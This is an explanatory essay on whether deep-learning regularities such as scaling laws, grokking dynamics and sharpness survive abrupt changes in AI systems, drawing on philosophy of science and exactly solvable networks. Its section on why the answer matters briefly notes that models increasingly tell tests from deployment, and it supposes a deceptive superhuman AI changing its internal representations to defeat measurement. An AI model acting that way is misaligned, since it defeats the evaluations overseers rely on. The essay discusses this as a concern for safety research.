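# Can machine learning find laws that survive sudden changes in AI systems?

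## Where the question comes from and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems rely on it. Researchers have found many regularities in how such programs learn and perform, and some look like laws. But the programs change abruptly as they grow or as developers change their methods, and a regularity from one generation may fail in the next. A *robust law* is a regularity that keeps predicting correctly after such a change, within limits stated in advance. A *candidate law* has not yet passed that test.

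### How neural networks learn

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by the strengths of the connections, adds the products and passes on a result. These strengths are the network's weights, also called parameters, and large models have billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network in which early layers detect edges and deeper layers combine them into faces. The network learns these features during training, without anyone programming them.

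Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a formula turns its error into a single number, the loss. For a language model the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −log p: zero for a perfect prediction, and larger the smaller p was. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss L would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step downhill:

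new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times on fresh batches of examples. The run's compute is the amount of calculation it takes, and the word also covers the chips that do it.

Developers build a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens across a very large body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training adapts this base model to its intended use. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or action, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code works. Unlike in pretraining, where the text is fixed, the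 model learns partly from its own outputs.

### Two claims from 2022

The idea that more of the same can behave differently is older than deep learning. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) argued that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't enable us to rebuild the rest of science from them. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. The same quantum mechanics governs all three, yet sugar has a lasting left- or right-handed shape, a property that makes little sense for ammonia. Superconductivity is a harder case, because physicists had every law they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. Anderson allowed that there may be no useful parallel between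 simple physical systems and truly complex biological or cultural ones.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, drew the parallel anyway. In January 2022 he argued that machine learning systems would often show emergent behaviour. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes this as new capabilities that nobody designed and that result simply from scaling. He gave four historical examples. Cheap storage made learning from data practical (a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990), and cheap compute later let deep networks overtake simpler methods. Large language models then became able to pick up a task from a few examples, and some networks showed a delayed form of learning known as grokking. He dated these to roughly 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends were breaking more and more often. This undermines pure extrapolation,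 because extrapolating that pattern predicts that other trends will break. Four hand-picked cases are thin support for the inference, and Steinhardt conceded that selection and recency may have shaped the list. He also relied on how common emergence is in other sciences.

Steinhardt's second claim, made in February, was that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far, including across the abrupt changes. This is compatible with his first claim, because a curve can break from its earlier trend while a more general finding about the same systems still holds. Researchers still have to work out which generalisation is right and what might break it. He supported the second claim with an argument from biology and with three regularities in deep learning, concerning adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors), data efficiency and behaviour in unfamiliar situations. He also proposed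 a test. If the young science of machine learning found important regularities within about five years, and these survived repeated phase transitions, that would be objective evidence that its findings can generalise.

### Three kinds of phase transition

In this discussion, "phase transition" is a loose term for an abrupt qualitative change in a system. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), a study of how reasoning changes with model size, reviews earlier work that applies the term both to changes during training and to differences between small and large models. Changes in the methods of AI development are a third case, and it helps to keep all three separate.

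A *sudden change in training* happens within one training run. The standard example is grokking. In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on artificial mathematical tasks. After 1,000 steps the networks answered every training example correctly but almost no new ones. Accuracy on new examples began to climb only after around 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found a milder delay in ordinary pretraining. They tested whether models of 35 to 130 million parameters gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. In five of the six grammar datasets that met the selection criteria, accuracy reached 80% earlier on pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on the other pairs. The delayed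 improvement does not always come. In the arithmetic experiments of *Too Big to Think* (2025), accuracy on familiar kinds of sums levelled off near 98%, while accuracy on a held-out combination of digits stayed at zero however long training went on.

A *jump with scale* is a sudden difference in performance between smaller and larger models trained in the same way. When OpenAI tested its GPT-3 family of language models on translation, with only a few examples in the prompt, the BLEU score rose from about 5 at 100 million parameters to about 25 at 400 million. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI had not trained the models specifically to translate from a handful of examples.

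A *change of method* separates generations of AI. For about a decade, most progress came from larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra compute when the model is used. Developers now train reasoning systems to write out intermediate steps before answering. They also build agents, which combine a model with tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with little supervision.

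If a law survives one kind of transition, that is weak evidence that it will survive the others, because different things stay fixed in each. During a single run, the network's size, its data and its loss formula are usually all constant, and only the weights change. Across scale, the size changes too, often along with the amount of data, but the training method stays the same. A change of method can replace both the loss formula and the source of the data. A formula that predicts next-token loss from compute might hold through every abrupt change in training and across a thousandfold increase in size, yet give no guidance on a system whose further training rewards correct answers, since that training is no longer designed to lower next-token loss. Conversely, a regularity might hold in small models both before and after reinforcement learning and then fail in a large one.

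### Where the physics is exact

In physics, a phase transition is a point where a system's free energy, the function from which its large-scale properties follow, is non-analytic, meaning that it has a kink or some subtler break in smoothness. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) states that, as a consequence, no finite system can have one. True transitions exist only in the limit of infinitely many parts. Random fluctuations in quantities such as the energy become negligible in that limit, because they shrink relative to the total like 1/√N for N parts. The difference between finite and infinite hardly matters for boiling, because a litre of water has more than 10²⁵ molecules, but it may matter a good deal for a neural network.

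Some simplified networks do meet the strict definition. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a single layer of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. The layer's task was to copy the previous token. The mathematics comes down to an order parameter m, a number that measures how strongly a given pattern of attention is present, with probability

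p(m) ∝ exp[−Λ s(m)]

where Λ grows with the size of the system and the shape of s depends on the amount of training data. For large Λ almost all the probability sits at the lowest point of s. With softmax attention, the standard form, s has two valleys, one for weak copying and one for strong copying. At about 300 training sequences the strong-copying valley becomes the deeper one and m jumps from one to the other. This is a first-order transition. With linear attention, a simplified form, a different pattern appears first: the layer begins to weigh all positions equally, and the strength of that pattern grows continuously from zero (a second-order transition). Copying arrives later through a crossover, which is a fast but smooth change with no break in the mathematics. Networks trained by a standard method followed the predicted curves closely.

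The order of a transition affects whether it can be predicted. Fluctuations grow before a second-order transition, but the quantities that Lavie and colleagues track show no warning sign before the first-order jump. Their result is exact only in the limit, and the jump becomes more gradual at finite size. The result also concerns the amount of training data, not time within a run, so it does not directly explain a grokking curve. They name a two-layer network as the natural next step, which is still far from a full-size language model.

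In most of deep learning, "phase transition" remains an analogy. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a caution from the physicist Yasaman Bahri and colleagues that networks learn far from thermal equilibrium, so the term is a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime. Jumps in scale also raise a problem of measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, separates jumps that the choice of metric creates from finite-size transitions and from the real formation of a new mechanism. For example, steady improvement on each digit of an answer looks like a leap when only complete answers count. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability 0.8, the whole answer is right about 11% of the time; at 0.95, the figure is 60%. The analogy is loosest for a change of method, because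 no single quantity can be varied gradually to move AI development from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

### The argument from biology

Steinhardt thought biology was a closer analogy to machine learning than physics was. Evolution and gradient descent are both optimisation processes that assemble simple parts into wholes that are hard to understand. The laws of physics reflect fundamental symmetries that machine learning probably lacks, so he did not base his argument on the success of physics.

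His main example was the phage group, an informal network of biologists that formed around Max Delbrück in about 1940. They studied bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, because these were the simplest living system available. Most biologists worked on more complex organisms, and some doubted that anything learned from phages would matter elsewhere. In 1952 Salvador Luria, a member of the group, found that phages grown in one strain of bacteria could lose the ability to multiply in a related strain. Later work traced this to restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that cut foreign DNA, which became the foundation of genetic engineering. Steinhardt's other example is the *lac* operon of the bacterium *E. coli*, a cluster of genes controlled by a single switch. *Diauxic Inhibition*, a history of Jacques Monod's early research, recounts that the operon model brought Monod, François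 Jacob and André Lwoff the Nobel Prize in 1965.

Human cells do not defend themselves with restriction enzymes, but the enzymes are useful because human DNA has the same chemistry as viral DNA, so they cut both. Operons are also rare in humans, but the broader finding that proteins switch genes on and off by binding to DNA holds across life. These examples therefore support Steinhardt's claim in its careful form.

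The obvious objection is that all life shares a common ancestry, while neural networks do not. Steinhardt had some sympathy with this but gave two replies. First, shared ancestry does not guarantee consistent trends. Some bacteria and viruses have circular genomes, and a human has 30 trillion cells where a bacterium has one, yet most of the essential findings hold. Second, the bet on phages was far from obvious at the time. He argued that some mechanism lies behind every finding that generalises, but that it is often obvious only in hindsight.

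The point about hindsight is weaker than it looks, because biologists already had a reason to expect unity when Delbrück first encountered phages in 1937. *The unseen world*, an essay on the history of microbiology, quotes the biochemist Albert Kluyver: "From elephant to butyric acid bacterium—it is all the same". *Asking a question*, a microbiologist's memoir, dates the remark to the 1920s. However, Kluyver's evidence came from metabolism, while the phage group was betting on heredity. Neural networks also have a kind of inheritance, since most leading models share the transformer architecture, gradient-based training and much of the same internet text. This may explain why findings transfer between them, but it is less reassuring about a change of method, which can alter what they share.

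A commenter on Steinhardt's post raised a different difficulty. The phage group already knew a good deal about the organisms it ultimately wanted to understand, but AI researchers are more like aliens who study *E. coli* to learn about the intelligent beings on Earth without having met any. The aliens might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two or navigate mainly by chemical gradients. This objection seems right about future transitions. For past ones, researchers can study models from before and after the change and check which findings held. Steinhardt's answer to a related worry also applies here, though only to networks that already exist. He noted that findings in economics often fail to transfer, but that economists can rarely run controlled experiments, whereas experiments on neural networks are quick and easy.

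### What depends on the answer

Safety researchers face this limit every day. They test safeguards, search for signs of deception and study the effects of training on current models, but many of their concerns are about more capable future ones. If their findings hold across phase transitions, the work they do now will help protect against risks from later models. If not, researchers may have to repeat much of it for each generation, possibly with little time. Lavie and colleagues note that a model that gains abilities without warning could move into a higher risk class before anyone has prepared.

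The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in use. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment. A finding such as "models trained this way behave well under test" could then remain true but no longer indicate how those models behave outside tests.

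Some critics go further and argue that empirical work will be useless against a deceptive AI much smarter than humans, because it could change its internal representations to defeat the measurements. Steinhardt agreed that measurement would fail then, but thought it would already be too late to rescue the situation. He saw the task as steering training away from ever producing such a system. This approach relies on findings from earlier, weaker models, which would have to hold through whatever transitions follow.

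## What would count as a law of deep learning

A finding about today's models can fit all the evidence so far and still give no reason to expect it to hold in later ones. Philosophers of science have worked for decades on how to tell which findings have a chance of holding, mostly with examples from physics and biology, and we can build a usable test for deep learning from their answers.

### Which patterns support a prediction

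The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates the problem with two of Goodman's examples. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but a man in a room who happens to be a third son is no evidence that every man there is one. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so form can't explain why only the first works. Goodman called the statement about copper lawlike because its instances support it and it also covers cases that never arise, such as what would happen if the spoon in your hand were copper: it would conduct.

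Goodman's "new riddle of induction" makes the problem harder. Choose a future date t, and call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they predict different colors for an emerald first examined after t. Mentioning a date doesn't disqualify "grue", because people whose language began with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need the date to define "green". Goodman's solution was to prefer the better entrenched word, the one people have used more often in past predictions.

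Deep learning has a practical version of Goodman's riddle of induction. A loss curve that keeps falling as a power law and one that slowly levels off can nearly match at every model size tested so far, then diverge at the next. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that have a long history of successful predictions, but this is little help in so young a field because neither curve has such a history. A sudden break also can't be dismissed as absurd, because although emeralds do not change colour on a set date, water does turn to steam at a particular temperature.

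### Correlation and intervention

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, asked which changes a regularity can withstand, and was most interested in interventions. An intervention on X changes X from outside in a way that can affect Y only through X. Storms often follow a drop in a barometer's reading because low air pressure causes both. If someone repeatedly moved the barometer's needle to a random position and nailed it there, the storms would come and go as before, and the correlation would disappear. But if someone heats a gas in a rigid container, the pressure rises as the gas law predicts. Woodward calls a relationship that holds under such interventions invariant, and the range of changes it withstands its domain of invariance.

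Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would give an accurate relation between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed, and a driver could rely on it. But a hill, a headwind or a change in the engine would break the relation, while the laws of thermodynamics that govern the engine would still hold.

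Woodward (2001) points out in *Law and Explanation in Biology* that counting the changes a relationship survives is not enough, because the changes must bear on the relationship. Even a correlation between two effects of one cause survives any change in the price of tea in China.

A comparable correlation in AI is that newer models score higher on tests. Release date has predicted scores well for years, but it doesn't cause them. If a developer repeated an old training run today with the same data, method and compute, the new model would score about as well as the original. The learning rate is a better candidate for a cause, because a researcher can set it directly and see what changes. The difference between a correlation and a cause matters most when developers replace part of the training process, because that may break the correlation.

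### Whether biology has laws

Steinhardt took his main examples from biology, where philosophers disagree about whether there are any laws at all. *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (Beatty, 1995) argues that there are none. In Beatty's view, every generalisation about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that nothing in nature made necessary. His central case is Mendel's first law, which holds that half of an organism's sperm or egg cells carry one member of each gene pair and half carry the other. Genes influence this process, and some bias the ratio. Natural selection made the even split common and could one day make it rare. Beatty also defends a stronger kind of contingency, in which evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point under the same pressures, because mutations are random and there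 are several ways to adapt to any one environment.

Much of what researchers know about neural networks seems to depend on both developers' choices and chance. Developers chose the transformer and next-token prediction, and could drop either. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end in different solutions.

One way to protect a contingent law from exceptions is to add conditions. If Mendel's law covers only organisms in certain circumstances, organisms outside those circumstances don't make it false. Beatty replies that the conditions must not already imply the conclusion. The same problem can arise in machine learning. "Loss follows a power law in well-trained models" is true by definition, and therefore uninformative, if "well-trained" means that the loss lies on the curve.

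Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, accepted most of Beatty's biology but rejected his conclusion. She argued that every law outside logic depends on some condition. Fourier's law of heat conduction depends on the universe not having a uniform temperature, a condition that arose in its first minutes and is very unlikely to change. Mendel's law depends on a complicated and much less stable set of conditions. Because this stability is a matter of degree, there is no sharp line between laws and accidents. Mitchell judges a generalisation by what it entitles people to expect, how strongly they may expect it, and how far beyond the original evidence.

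Some biological rules may also be more stable than Beatty allowed. *Laws of biological design* (2010) argues that the rule for the protein shells of spherical viruses is a genuine law. The number of subunits in a shell is 60T, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers, which gives 60, 180, 240 and so on. Evolution need not have produced spherical viruses, but the ones that exist obey the rule. Similarly, a constraint that follows from the mathematics of a training method might hold for neural networks as long as developers keep using that method, whatever other design choices they make.

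Mitchell's position, that laws can be more or less stable, is more useful here because experiments can determine how much can change before a given regularity fails. If laws had to be free of all contingency, deep learning would have none and there would be nothing to investigate.

### Laws that stop at a transition

Boyle's law shows that a regularity can fail at a phase transition and still deserve the name of law. At a fixed temperature, the pressure P and volume V of a gas obey

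P × V = constant

According to Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. If steam at half an atmosphere is kept at 100 °C and compressed to half its volume, its pressure rises to about one atmosphere, as the law predicts. Halving the volume again should raise the pressure to two atmospheres, but it stays at about one because the steam is turning into water. Physicists still teach Boyle's law, but as a law of gases that are far from condensing.

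Other laws reach further. The van der Waals equation, for one mole of gas, is

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

where T is the temperature, R is a constant shared by all gases, a reflects the attraction between molecules and b the space they take up. Woodward notes that it holds wherever the simple gas law does and in some conditions where that law breaks down, and that it helps to explain phase transitions. The conservation of mass is more robust still: a gram of steam becomes a gram of water. Boyle's law is therefore a law with a domain of validity but is not robust to condensation, while the conservation of mass is.

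Physics also has regularities that belong to the transition itself. As a liquid and its vapour warm up together in a sealed vessel, their densities approach each other, and at a critical temperature T_c the difference vanishes. This temperature is particular to the substance: 31 °C for carbon dioxide and 374 °C for water. Just below it,

density difference ∝ (T_c − T)^β

and the critical exponent β is about 0.33 for both. Certain magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent as they warm towards critical temperatures of their own. The van der Waals equation gives 0.5, so even this broader law is wrong at the critical point.

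Physicists explain the agreement with a technique called the renormalisation group. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes its central idea, which is that when a system is viewed at larger and larger scales, most of its details stop mattering and only a few combined effects remain important. The number of dimensions is one of the details that still matter for β. In a two-dimensional version of the same kind of magnet, β is 1/8, so universality also has a limited domain. A law of deep learning might likewise describe how a sudden change unfolds, even if the point at which it happens differs between networks.

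### Five conditions

Together these arguments suggest five conditions that a candidate law should meet before anyone calls it robust.

1. **A precise statement.** It names the quantities involved, how to measure them and how large an error it allows. Otherwise two people can look at one result and disagree about whether the law held.
2. **A domain fixed in advance.** It lists the architectures, data, scales and training methods it covers. Boyle's law can have limits without becoming empty, but Beatty's warning rules out limits that someone draws around the failures afterwards.
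3. **Prediction beyond the fitted data.** Goodman's riddle shows that incompatible claims can fit the same observations perfectly, so only new cases can separate them.
4. **Survival of a named phase transition.** The transition has to lie inside the domain and has to be relevant to the law. Surviving a change in the price of tea earns no credit.
5. **Content that could have been false.** Some possible result would count against it.

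The field is weakest at predicting beyond the fitted data. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that deep learning has relatively few predictive theories that extrapolate reliably to distant regimes, though it counts scaling laws and the choice of learning rates for larger models as successes.

The requirement that a claim could have been false comes from Karl Popper. The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains his reasoning in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019). Popper agreed with David Hume that no number of favourable instances can justify a general claim, and concluded that science works by exposing its claims to refutation. The other conditions support this requirement because it is hard to refute a claim that is vague or whose domain can shrink.

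None of the five requires an explanation. Simon and colleagues list Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's laws among those that scientists found as regularities before they could explain them. But an explanation helps in choosing the domain, because it shows which changes should matter.

### Breadth against precision

A less detailed claim can usually cover more cases. For example, "loss falls as compute grows" is vaguer than "loss falls as a power law of compute", which is vaguer than "in this family of models, loss falls as a power law of compute with exponent 0.05". Any result that fits the most detailed version also fits the vaguest, so the vaguest is at least as likely to survive. But it is also the least useful to a company deciding whether a larger training run is worth the money.

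How precise a law needs to be depends on what it is used for. In Mitchell's example, a crude relation between a chemical and an insect's death may be enough to wipe out a pest, but raising the fertility of bees may take a much more detailed account. Breadth and precision do not always conflict. The van der Waals equation is both more accurate and more widely valid than the ideal gas law, but it requires measuring two constants, a and b, separately for each gas.

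If researchers can choose a law's level of detail after each failure, they will nearly always find a version broad enough to have held. Mitchell recounts that biologists first proposed the *lac* operon as the explanation of gene regulation in all organisms, and later had to add several other mechanisms, though the broader finding about proteins and DNA survived. It would be more informative to register several versions before a transition, from vague to exact, and see which ones fail.

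### Three claims before the evidence

Three one-line claims about neural networks illustrate the conditions. Each is a common summary of a body of research, and the scores here apply only to the claim's wording.

*Every network has adversarial examples.* This claim is the broadest and the least precise. If any alteration counts, it is trivial, since one can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If only small alterations count, a network that gives the same answer to every input is an exception. A better version might cover all image classifiers that are at least 90% accurate on a named test. It would predict that an attacker who knows the weights can change at least half of their correct answers without altering any pixel by more than 3% of its range. Even the short version makes a prediction about every network not yet built, but it is hard to refute. A failed search for adversarial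 examples may only mean that the search was poor, so a refutation needs a mathematical proof that a network has none. The better version is refuted as soon as an agreed set of attacks changes fewer than half of a classifier's correct answers.

*Loss falls as a power law.* If the resource is compute, C, this means L = aC^(−α), where a and α are constants. The claim gives the shape of the curve but doesn't specify the resource, the values of the constants, or the data on which to measure the loss. Simon and colleagues limit it to models "within an architectural family", which partly specifies where it applies. Because a and α come from fitting the curve to existing models, a good fit to those models is weak evidence for the claim. It becomes a prediction when researchers fix both constants using small models and then train a much larger one. That prediction could easily turn out false, for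 example if the loss stopped falling.

*Sharpness settles near 2 divided by the learning rate.* Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss at the network's current weights. This claim is the most exact of the three. It has no constants to fit, and only the word "near" needs a tolerance. At a learning rate of 0.02 the sharpness should level off near 100, and at 0.01 near 200. A researcher can change the rate and see whether the sharpness changes as predicted, which is the kind of intervention Woodward had in mind. The claim's domain is narrow, however. Simon and colleagues state it for typical networks under full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. Developers train large language models on a small batch at a time, so the claim as worded does not cover those models.

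| Condition | Every network has adversarial examples | Loss falls as a power law | Sharpness settles near 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise statement | No | Shape only | Yes, given a tolerance |
| Domain fixed in advance | Unlimited | Not in the short form | Yes, once it names full-batch training |
| Prediction beyond the fitted data | Yes, for any new network | Only with the constants fixed first | Yes, nothing to fit |
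| Survival of a named transition | None named | None named | None named |
| Could have been false | Hard to refute | Yes | Yes |

None of the claims in the table specifies a transition it should survive, and each would need to be tested on a different one. Researchers could track sharpness through a sudden change in training, such as grokking. They could test whether a power law fitted to small models still holds after a sudden jump with scale. The claim about adversarial examples is broad enough to cover a change of method, but researchers would first have to define a "small alteration" for a system that reads text and uses tools.

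### What theorists ask of a theory

Simon and 13 colleagues believe that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They set seven goals for it. It should be fundamental, starting from a first-principles description of training, and mathematical, making unambiguous quantitative statements. It should be predictive, with claims that simple, repeatable measurements support. It should be comprehensive enough to describe training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, and intuitive enough to give simple insight. It should be useful, for example by reducing trial and error and giving safety work firmer foundations. Finally, it should be humble, which means being solid in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot.

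"Predictive" and "humble" matter most for robustness, and they overlap with the five conditions but don't replace them. The group requires that experiments clearly confirm a theory's predictions, but not that the predictions be made before a phase transition. So a theory could match every experiment on current networks and still be untested on the next generation.

They use "humility" to mean teaching a theory's limits along with the theory, as physicists do. They expect learning mechanics to break down in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. For safety, the concern is instead whether the theory will break down in systems larger and stranger than any yet built. A theory that is explicit about its limits for toy networks may give little indication of where its upper limit lies.

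### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

The difference between a claim that could fail and one that couldn't is especially clear in the debate over scale. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the popular idea that more compute brings more intelligence. The weak version is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law of compute. The strong version adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. A further assumption links the two: to predict data well, a model has to compress it, and the best compression is something like a simulation of whatever produced the data.

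They argue that the weak hypothesis is falsifiable because the loss could stop falling or follow some other curve. They cite early results in which the exponent ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across tasks in vision, language and audio. Ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 15% at the lowest exponent and about 55% at the highest. The tasks share a power-law form but have different exponents. This is a weaker kind of universality than in physics, where fluids and magnets have the same critical exponents.

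They nevertheless call the weak hypothesis uninteresting, since few people would care about loss if it had no connection to what models can do. That is a little harsh, because by their own account engineers use scaling laws to choose the size of a model and its dataset before they pay for the training run. Even if loss is dull, anyone can measure it, so it is a good quantity for testing whether laws survive transitions.

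Their objection to the strong hypothesis is more serious. The hypothesis does not specify which abilities will emerge, or when. Supporters can count a new skill in a larger model as confirmation, and if none appears, they can wait for the next model. Unpredictability is part of the hypothesis, so no particular outcome contradicts it. Cognitive scientists also describe human abilities as emergent, but they start from abilities people are known to have and propose mechanisms that experiments can rule out.

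Measurement adds to the difficulty. The way a test is scored can by itself make a skill seem to appear suddenly, as with the ten-digit answers. What a test measures in a machine may also be unclear. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is evidence of a common underlying ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that the same holds for language models, and so regard the models' IQ scores as effectively meaningless.

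These faults come from how people usually state the hypothesis, and they can be fixed. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to predict exact abilities before scaling up, use several kinds of metric, and preregister their hypotheses and analyses (put them on record before the experiment). A testable version of the strong hypothesis would name an ability, a test, a pass mark and an amount of compute, and it would be wrong if models trained with that much compute still failed the test.

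## Theory: laws derived from simplified networks

Explaining why a law holds helps determine where it applies, and the most complete explanation is a derivation from the equations that describe training. However, theorists can solve these equations exactly only for networks much simpler than a language model.

### The case for a learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues set out their evidence that such derivations are growing into a theory, the "learning mechanics" whose goals are described above. The field has an advantage that few sciences share. Developers specify the architecture, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the weights, so researchers don't have to infer the equations of motion, and they can record every weight at every step. The subject is still hard because billions of weights affect one another and natural data has no simple description. The group therefore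 focuses on aggregate quantities, such as the loss over many examples, and on typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

They point to five bodies of work. Some simplified networks have exact solutions, and others become simple in the limit of infinite size. Quantities such as loss and sharpness follow short empirical formulas. Theorists can separate the effects of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the number of units per layer) from the rest of training. Networks with different designs and data often behave alike and form similar internal representations. Theorists derive the exact solutions and the limits from equations, and try to explain the empirical formulas and the similarities after they have been measured.

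### An exactly solvable network

In a deep linear network, each unit only multiplies and adds. Stacking such layers doesn't widen the range of functions the network can compute, since several linear steps in a row amount to one, but it does change how the network learns. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which extends the approach to networks with nonlinear units, describes linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

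Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case with one hidden layer. They split the relation between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s that anyone can compute from the data before training. Suppose the weights for one pattern have size a in the first layer and b in the second. The network then reproduces the pattern with strength ab, and gradient descent in very small steps gives

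τ da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each layer holds the other back, because a can't grow quickly while b is close to zero, and the reverse. If the two start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

Growth is slow while u is tiny, fastest when u reaches half of s, and slow again as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the pattern is half learned at

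t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

For example, if a network learns two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.001, it has half learned the strong one at about 1.04τ and the weak one at about 3.45τ. By 1.5τ it has learned 98% of the strong pattern and 2% of the weak one. The total squared error starts near 17 (4² + 1²), drops to just under 1 by 1.5τ, and is still about 0.9 at 2τ before falling almost to zero. The error curve alone would show two sudden improvements with a plateau between them. Smaller starting weights make the steps look even more abrupt. From u₀ = 0.000001, the weak pattern takes 6.9τ to reach the halfway point, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes only 2.2τ.

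A single smooth equation covers the plateau, the jump and everything afterwards, so this law survives a sudden change in training. It also does well on the other conditions for a robust law. The data and the starting weights fix the time of each jump before the run begins, and a jump at the wrong time would refute the formula. But its domain is narrow, because the derivation needs uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and starting weights arranged so that the patterns don't compete. Saxe and colleagues relaxed this last condition in simulations with small random starting weights and 32 inputs that each had 1,000 features. The learning curves stayed reasonably close to the formula, even for a network with nonlinear units, but Saxe and colleagues warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

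Researchers have since seen many nonlinear networks learn simple functions before complex ones. It is less certain that these results extend to language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, notes that nobody has fully established a link between these dynamics and the way attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) specialise in realistic transformers. The review also describes another way a jump can arise. In controlled experiments, many heads gradually develop the same behaviour, and only their combined effect changes sharply. In grokking, the network already fits its training examples when the jump comes, so an equation driven by the remaining training error, s − u, can't explain the delay by itself.

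### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists simplify a neural network by letting the number of units in a layer, N, go to infinity, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to a tank of gas. They can then describe the population of units without tracking each one. The output adds up contributions from all N units, so it needs a multiplier that shrinks as N grows, and the choice of multiplier changes how the network learns.

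With a multiplier of 1/√N, the output moves by 1 if every unit shifts its contribution by 1/√N, since N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. In a layer of a million units, each shifts by only one thousandth. With a multiplier of 1/N, every unit has to shift by 1. The 1/√N network is in the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move and the network behaves like a linear model with features fixed by its random starting weights. Theorists can work out its whole course of training and predict its error on new data. The 1/N network is in the rich regime, where the features change to suit the task. Real networks usually learn features, so theory based on the lazy regime tends to overestimate how much data they need.

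The same split appears in networks of finite size. Simon and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of those three units. With a multiplier of 30 and the same network size and data, the loss also fell but the weights barely moved. A law derived for lazy networks can therefore fail when a developer changes one scale factor, so any statement of where the law holds must specify the regime. Lazy theory may still be useful for later stages of training, because some evidence suggests that fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, is close to linear in the weights.

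### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists think of practical neural networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. In this view, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, finite size saves data, memory and compute but generally makes networks worse. Adding units and layers is like refining the grid into which a weather model divides the atmosphere, which reduces the forecast's error.

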